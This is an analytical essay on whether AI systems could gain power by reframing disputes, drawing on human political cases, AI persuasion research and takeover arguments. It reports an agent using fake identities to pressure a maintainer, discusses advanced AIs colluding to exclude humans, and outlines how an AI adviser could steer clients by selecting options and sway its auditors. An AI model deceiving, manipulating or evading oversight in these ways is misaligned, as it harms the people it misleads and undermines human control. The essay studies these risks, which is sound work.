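In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent it was testing had used fake identities to pressure a real maintainer, who refused. MJ Rathbun had been open about being an AI, and Shambaugh closed its request for that reason. An agent that pretends to be several people avoids that objection and can also make its demand look popular. Schattschneider advised the weaker side to bring in more of the audience, and an agent can use fake identities to make it look as if it has done so.

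The tactic has worked before, probably for human attackers. In 2022 several accounts complained that Lasse Collin, the lone maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, was too slow and should hand over some control. Collin, who had mentioned problems with his mental health, gave a helpful contributor called Jia Tan more and more responsibility. In 2024 Jia Tan hid a back door in the software, which an engineer, Andres Freund, discovered before it spread widely. Investigators suspect that the complaining accounts and Jia Tan were part of the same operation, but nobody has established who ran it.

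Collin was exhausted and working alone, and somebody had spent more than two years earning his trust. Matplotlib had several maintainers and a written policy. These differences probably mattered more than the quality of anyone's arguments, although a patient agent could presumably look for maintainers in Collin's position.

### Whether the law recognises an AI

MJ Rathbun lacked standing in Matplotlib because the project recognised only human contributors. Courts treat AI systems similarly. A legal person can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Companies are legal persons, and so is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, under a 2017 law that provides for two human guardians to act for it. No country appears to give AI systems this general status. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons".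 More than 150 experts objected in 2018, partly because manufacturers might use the status to escape liability, and the Commission did not take up the idea.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho denied personhood to AI, animals and features of the environment in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and preventing them from marrying, owning property or running companies. The enacted bans are ordinary state laws, which a later legislature could repeal.

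Courts have ruled on the narrower questions of whether an AI can be an inventor or an author. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on inventions that he said his AI system had made. A US appeals court in 2022 and Britain's Supreme Court in 2023 held that an inventor must be human. Another US court held in 2025 that an author must be human under copyright law. Thaler had to bring every case himself because his system could not. Each court was interpreting a particular statute, so none decided whether a legislature could make an AI a legal person.

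An AI might get round this by controlling a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law could allow a limited liability company to continue with no human members, under an operating agreement that lets software make its decisions. Other scholars think he misreads the statutes, and a court could refuse to accept the arrangement. Even if it worked, a company can appear in a US federal court only through a licensed lawyer. The AI would still need at least one human to represent the company there, though it might be able to pay for one.

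An AI's lack of personhood also means that nobody can sue it. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This puts responsibility on a human or a company, provided the victim can identify them. Shambaugh never publicly identified MJ Rathbun's operator.

### The users who campaigned for GPT-4o

An AI without standing can still benefit from people who have it. Many ChatGPT users grew fond of the warm manner of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested under the slogan "#keep4o". Some had built their work around the model, while others described losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and he later promised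 plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

The protesters also reframed their complaint. Huiqian Lai's *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), a study of 1,482 social media posts, found that taking away people's choice of model helped turn individual grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. A company can dismiss a customer's preference for an older product more easily than a complaint about paying customers' right to choose.

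The success lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, though given the size of ChatGPT's audience that could still be several hundred thousand people. More than 20,000 people signed a petition, and others filled the live chat of an Altman interview with messages about GPT-4o. OpenAI retired the model on the planned date, two days after MJ Rathbun published its article.

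In August the protesters wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI could restore it quickly and charge for it. By February few customers were using the model, and keeping it had become a legal and reputational risk. Several families had sued OpenAI, claiming the model had encouraged relatives who later killed themselves. The users could cancel their subscriptions, but had no vote in the company and no legal right to a particular model.

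The campaign shows that an AI can acquire committed human supporters, which MJ Rathbun mostly failed to do by arguing for its rights. GPT-4o gained its supporters through months of private conversation, and there is no good evidence that it was trying to recruit anyone. OpenAI's training probably helped. In April 2025 the company had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter people too much, and it blamed the flattery partly on training that gave weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. Most of the protesters wanted, for their own sake, to keep a product they valued, and we can't assume they would have backed the model on an issue that did not affect them.

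## What the cases have in common, and whether superhuman skill would decide such contests

The table compares the five human contests with the three bodies of evidence about AI.

| Case | What the actor redefined | Who judged | What the actor had to know | What it needed besides skill | Did the other side give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve gas vote, 1970 | A danger to one region became a threat to the Senate's treaty power | Senators | That many of them would defend that power | A seat, a bill open to amendment, colleagues' votes | The ban became law, but the army had probably dropped the plan already |
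| Algeria, 1954–62 | An internal French matter became a question of self-determination | UN members, France's allies, French voters | What new states and Washington wanted | An army that survived, friendly neighbours, other states' votes | Yes |
| Tet Offensive, 1968 | A lost battle became a broken American promise | American voters and presidential advisers | That support for the war was weakening | About 84,000 soldiers, and American boasts that came after the plan | Partly |
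| Philippines and China | Ownership of reefs became their legal classification | Five arbitrators | Which questions China had not excluded | Membership of the convention, and some way to enforce the award, which it lacked | No |
| Mauritius and Britain | A territorial quarrel became unfinished decolonisation | International judges, UN members | Which forums could act without British consent | Other states' votes, decades of patience, willingness to keep the base | Britain signed a treaty but has not ratified it |
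| AI persuasion experiments | Nothing, since the researchers fixed the question | Paid participants | Facts about the issue | People who had agreed to listen | Many did, mostly not for long |
| AI searches for loopholes | What a rule allows | Experts and a simulator | The rules and how they interact | Outside the laboratory, a person able to use the gap | Nobody tested this |
| Matplotlib agent | A rejected code change became discrimination | The maintainers, then readers | What open-source developers value | Recognition as a contributor, which it lacked | No |

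Most of what the human actors needed to know was public, including Byrd's declaration on Okinawa and the list of subjects that China had excluded from arbitration. The skill lay in connecting a known text with a dispute that nobody had thought it applied to, and an AI that reads faster than any legal team should find more of these connections. But reading faster would not give it a Senate seat, an army or the votes of sixty governments. The Matplotlib agent appealed to principles its audience held, as Magnuson and the FLN had done, but it failed to persuade the people who controlled the code.

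Among the stronger sides, China also had much more to lose by conceding than Britain did. Britain could keep its base, while China would have had to abandon bases it had just built.

Paul Reichler's three cases allow a rough comparison because the lawyer was the same in each. All three clients won their main legal arguments, but the United States vetoed enforcement, China stayed where it was, and only Britain opened negotiations. Something other than the quality of the advocacy evidently caused the different outcomes after judgment.

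These cases don't rule out that far greater skill would make a difference, because all the people in them had roughly human abilities. Similarly, someone who studied only chess games between equally strong grandmasters might conclude that skill hardly affects results, and would learn nothing about how those players would do against a modern chess program. The table also can't be used to estimate a success rate, because people mostly remember reframings that worked or failed dramatically.

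### The argument for a large advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an advanced AI might have. One is social manipulation, which covers modelling and persuading people. He suggests that an AI could use it to recruit human supporters, talk its guards into releasing it, or get governments to adopt a policy. Another is strategizing, the ability to plan for distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition. The other four are hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving AI systems, including the AI itself.

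This list suggests an answer to the objection that reframing needs more than skill, which is that a skilled actor can acquire much of what the table lists as "besides skill". If it lacks standing, it can earn money and hire someone who has standing, and if it lacks votes, it can find and organise people whose interests already match its aims. The FLN had no UN seat or territory when it began, and it gained sponsors, shelter and recognition partly through its own diplomacy. On this view, an AI with enough ability would assemble the conditions for victory before the dispute began.

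Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they hold that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it. They argue that one can predict the winner of a contest without predicting the moves, as when an amateur plays a strong chess program. The online supplement to the book's sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", is titled *Resources for Chapter 6* and describes trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as dicey.

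Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers vague theoretical arguments and parables instead of evidence. They have an interest in the matter, since they run a company that works on automating jobs, but the complaint is fair. Nobody can run an experiment on a system that does not exist, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue by analogy. The chess analogy assumes that the better player has pieces to move and that both sides must accept the result, and the human cases cast doubt on both assumptions.

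The number of AI copies may matter more than how clever each one is. In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could still win. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He specifies that he means defeat in the literal sense, which would take physical force or control of vital systems, rather than subtle manipulation of people. In Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional example, biology and technology also decide the outcome in the end. Neither argument therefore depends on an AI winning by reframing alone, and persuasion serves as a way to get money, helpers and time.

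Many copies of an AI could also prepare and present claims in every forum at once, including the postal union and the fisheries commissions, whereas Mauritius spent more than a decade moving from one forum to the next. The AI could read everything an opponent's officials had said. In both law of the sea cases, the arbitrators used a government's own public statements against it. Finding contradictions in such statements takes a lot of reading but little genius, so this is probably where an AI adviser would help most today.

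Evidence is mixed on whether knowing more about a person makes an AI better at persuading them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. But the 2025 study of 19 models by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personalising messages helped much less than better instructions or extra training. Both studies gave the AI only a few facts about each person. Years of someone's private messages might reveal far more, but nobody has published a good test of whether they would make an AI more persuasive.

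### Using words to buy time

A rising power may gain a great deal from an argument that only delays resistance. In *When Right Makes Might* (2018), the political scientist Stacie Goddard argues that established powers decide whether to confront a growing rival by listening to how it justifies what it takes. A rival that appeals to accepted rules seems to have limited aims, and it leaves the people who want to resist without a respectable argument.

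Prussia is one of Goddard's main cases. In 1864 it went to war with Denmark over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein. Otto von Bismarck, its chief minister, said Prussia was upholding a treaty that Denmark had broken, which reassured governments that cared about treaties. German nationalists could also see the war as a defence of fellow Germans. Goddard calls language that appeals to several audiences at once "multivocal". No great power came to Denmark's aid. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, by which time it dominated a united Germany.

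She explains British policy towards Hitler in a similar way. In 1938 he demanded the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia in the name of self-determination, a principle that Britain had endorsed after the First World War. The following March his troops occupied Prague, where most people were Czech, so that justification no longer fitted his actions. Within weeks Britain promised to defend Poland.

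Others explain the delay mostly by factors other than rhetoric. Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argued in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008) that British ministers in the 1930s conceded because they needed time to rearm. In 1864 Britain had no large army to send to Denmark and no ally willing to join it. If the established power could not have acted anyway, the rising power's rhetoric may only have given it a more dignified reason for doing nothing.

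Goddard's argument still strengthens the case for an AI advantage in one respect. An AI whose resources were growing would only need its opponents to hesitate for a few months, so it would matter less that the effects of persuasion decay. It might justify each new power to regulators in terms of safety and to ministers in terms of economic growth. But delay helps only an actor that is growing stronger in the meantime, as Prussia did with the best army in Europe.

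### Predicting the audience

Reframing depends on guessing how other people will react, sometimes years ahead. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argue that superior reasoning helps less the further ahead one plans. Powerful computers forecast tomorrow's weather much better than simple methods do. Over longer periods, small errors grow until the best model does no better than a seasonal average, and extra computing power doesn't help. They expect politics and business to work the same way, so that an AI would be much better as an engineer than as a chief executive.

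Barak and Edelman cite results from a reasoning test that Swedish men used to take when they entered the army. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and members of parliament 0.7, compared with 1.2 for doctors. If raw reasoning were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman say, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent.

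The data are weaker evidence about AI than they appear to be. The test did not measure how well the men understood other people, and we can infer little about a system far outside the human range from differences within it. However, heads of the smallest firms in the data scored only 0.4, so leaders of larger organisations did tend to score higher.

Long plans also have more places to go wrong. Barak and Edelman make this point about reinforcement learning, where an AI rewarded only at the end of a task learns nothing from attempts that fail along the way. Carrying out a plan presents the same problem. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of ending the attempt, a 50-step plan succeeds 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and a 200-step plan succeeds less than 2 per cent of the time.

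But a capable planner can respond to setbacks. In 2015 Mauritius failed to get a ruling on who was the coastal state of the Chagos Islands, then used the dissenting judges' argument in another forum. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI would need to find only one elaborate strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. That puts too much of the burden on them, because an AI that can't tell in advance which strategy will work gains little from the fact that one exists. Hanoi's planners expected the Tet Offensive to set off an uprising, which never came, and they benefited from speeches that Westmoreland had not yet given when they planned it.

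In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained human teams with simple automated tools. They think trained people already forecast such events about as well as anyone can, because the remaining error comes from chance.

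The evidence from 2026 does not settle the matter. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of eleven analyses, reports that as of May professional forecasters still beat individual AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus, though the AI systems were improving. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July, Scott Alexander discusses systems that add research tools and step-by-step procedures to ordinary models. One of these systems came third in Metaculus's spring tournament, behind two people. Alexander considers the two sides practically level, because the tournament had only about fifty questions and involved a lot of luck. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is a good test and expects a decisive answer within two years.

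AI forecasters may also succeed partly by drawing on other people's judgment. The Financial Times tested one on American interest-rate decisions and found that it only matched the betting and futures markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that the system had relied heavily on those markets. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has reason to look for flaws, but this one matters here because no market exists for how a particular judge or senator will respond to an argument that nobody has yet made.

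These works also differ on what superhuman forecasting would mean. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, points out that people cannot easily tell which errors come from chance and which from their own limits. Researchers' accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins had stalled at about 40 per cent before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90. But voters and ministers, unlike proteins, can change their minds when they hear a prediction about themselves.

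### Whose interests the new frame serves

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues later found AI more persuasive than debaters and canvassers, but that result does not refute the prediction, because agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice and giving away part of a £1 bonus requires very little. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people could give up £20.

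*AI is not normal technology* argues that the prediction is already starting to fail, and cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those deaths are reason enough to worry about chatbots' effects on vulnerable people. But they involved private conversations with individuals, so they are poor evidence of what an AI could do to a foreign minister who has a staff, a party and a reason to be suspicious.

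Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction may matter less for reframing than for other kinds of persuasion. Magnuson and the FLN did not ask their audiences to sacrifice anything, whereas Biafra asked African governments to put their own borders at risk and failed. Someone who reframes a contest well finds people whose interests already favour their side and shows them the connection. AI could be much better than people at this even if the prediction is right.

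Unlike the audience, the stronger opponent usually has to act against its interests, or at least against what it wanted. France left Algeria and Britain offered to give up the Chagos Islands after the consequences of refusing had grown worse, and no published evidence suggests that anyone persuaded their ministers to stop wanting the territories. To apply such pressure, an AI needs an audience that can withhold loans, votes or bases, and many strong opponents don't depend on one.

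### Busy audiences, slow forums and rival AIs

AI can write any number of messages, but people's attention is limited. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each viewer. They also expect messaging services to demand more proof of identity as AI improves. People might respond by distrusting clever arguments altogether. A comment quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* imagines an audience that judges speakers only by hard-to-fake signs of group membership. That would protect people from an unfamiliar AI, but not from a friend who repeats what an AI told him.

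Institutional procedures limit how much an AI could speed up these contests. The South China Sea arbitration took 42 months from claim to award. Suppose the lawyers spent a third of that time drafting. An AI that drafted instantly would bring the award forward by 14 months but could not shorten the other 28, when judges were reading, holding hearings and deliberating. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that organisations take decades to absorb a new technology, because people have to change how they work.

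Slow cases also protect whoever moves first, and an AI with many copies could pursue hundreds of them at once without getting tired. How much this helps depends on whether the AI is defending a position it already holds. In the South China Sea, delay hurt Philippine fishermen more than it hurt China, whose ships were already in place.

Rivals will have AI too. Barak and Edelman's central point is that a scheming AI would face people assisted by other AI systems, and would have to be stronger than both together. Alexander gives a small example. A founder told him he had used AI to turn $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events. The founder said he couldn't multiply his money by as much again, because his system had taken the easy winnings and people with similar systems were competing for the rest. Similarly, a new frame works best before the other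 side has prepared an answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work with AI. *AI is not normal technology* objects that this claim is true by definition, since any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the human team. It gives the example of "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program played together. For some years these teams beat programs playing alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer added anything.

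Politics differs from chess in a way that supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A chess program can play on without a human who adds nothing to its analysis, but a senator who adds nothing still has a vote. However, people can hand over their powers without losing any contest. *AI is not normal technology* points out that armed forces already use AI widely and that some people let it answer their email.

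Rival AI systems might also start cooperating. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that sufficiently advanced AIs could reach agreements with one another that excluded humans, so setting them against each other would stop working. If that happened, AI help for the weaker side's opponents would be of little use. The argument assumes that the AIs would share an interest in cooperating and could trust one another's promises, and nobody knows whether either condition would hold.

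### Overturning a lead of 52 to 48

An election shows how much the size and duration of a persuasive effect could matter. Suppose one side trails by 48 to 52, and that a point on the experiments' agreement scale is worth a point of the vote. Each point the side gains is one its opponent loses, so it needs a shift of just over 2. The share of voters it has to talk to is:

share to reach = shift needed ÷ effect of one conversation

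| Effect used | Points | Share of voters to reach |
|---|---|---|
| AI, straight after the conversation | 12.9 | About 16% |
| Human persuaders, straight after | 7.3 | Just over 27% |
| AI, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 | More than 100%, so impossible |

With the last figure, one conversation with every voter would bring the trailing side to only 49.9 per cent, so the campaign would have to hold its conversations shortly before polling day. If 30 million people vote, 16 per cent of them is 4.8 million, and 14-minute conversations with all of them would take 1.1 million hours. About 3,700 canvassers talking for 30 hours a week could do this in ten weeks, though with less effect. A large party might find that many volunteers, so having unlimited persuaders is not the main advantage. Getting 4.8 million people to sit through the conversation would be harder for either kind of campaign.

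How many voters the trailing side must reach depends on the opponent's campaign. If the opponent uses equally good AI and the effects add up, the trailing side must reach more voters than its opponent does, by 16 per cent of all voters. If the opponent sends human persuaders to the same number of voters, the trailing side gains a net 5.6 points among the voters both sides reach, and it needs both to reach about 36 per cent of all voters.

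None of this is a forecast, because agreement points are not votes. A rise of 12.9 points takes someone who starts at 45 on the scale past the midpoint, but not someone who starts at 30. In the experiments, 48 per cent of those who had first opposed the position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. But those conversations concerned policies, on which people are easier to move than on well-known candidates. If the effect were the 3.9 points that Lin and colleagues found when a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris to likely Trump voters, the trailing side would have to reach 51 per cent of the electorate, or nearly everyone on the other side.

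The example does show that a modest advantage matters most in close votes. Several of the UN votes on Algeria were decided by a single delegation, and a slightly better advocate could have changed any of them. But an average over thousands of strangers is weak evidence of how one delegate would respond when their government has sent instructions.

### Advising a person and acting alone

An AI that advises a government, party or company does not need standing of its own, because the client already has a vote, a right to sue or an army. The AI supplies what Reichler supplied to Mauritius. In the table, this help would have been most useful to actors who lacked only the right argument. It would make both many weaker parties and their stronger opponents more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, or the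 advantage could go mainly to those who can afford the best systems.

They add that even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the models could gain power by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A company whose system advised both sides of a dispute could influence the result without being a party to it. That advantage would come more from controlling the supply of models than from skill at any one argument.

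Clients can also ignore advice. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. His own movement has committed money and effort to this cause. The forecasters gave 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. He had just predicted that other people would be too stubborn to trust such systems, and he admits that he rejected the first answer that challenged his own view. Barak and Edelman expect company boards to be just as reluctant to follow a long strategy that an AI cannot explain in terms the boards can check.

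An AI acting for itself has to find substitutes for what a client would provide. Courts and legislatures do not recognise it, so it needs people to sign, sue and vote, and it must either tell them what it is or deceive them. It can sometimes attract money openly. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a following on social media, and fans of a cryptocurrency it promoted later gave it coins worth far more on paper. Andy Ayrey, the artist who ran the bot, still controlled its account and its money. Paid or devoted helpers would be more useful to an AI than followers, but any of them might reveal what they knew.

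The two roles can overlap. An AI with aims of its own might advise a recognised client honestly for years and use that position to serve those aims. It could do so without winning public arguments, by choosing which options the client saw and in what order. This would give it some of the power that McKelvey's agenda-setter has over voters who don't look ahead. If the same model advised most members of a legislature, it might have better information about their preferences than any whip. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a related danger, that an AI with the wrong goals could influence the people who audit it.

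A client can check an adviser of this kind by comparing its advice with that of other independent advisers, and a legislator who asks a colleague may learn of options that an AI left out. Those checks fail if the advisers are all copies of one model, or if nobody has time to ask. An AI in that position would rely on votes and authority that people had already given it access to, and would use its skill mostly to keep their trust.
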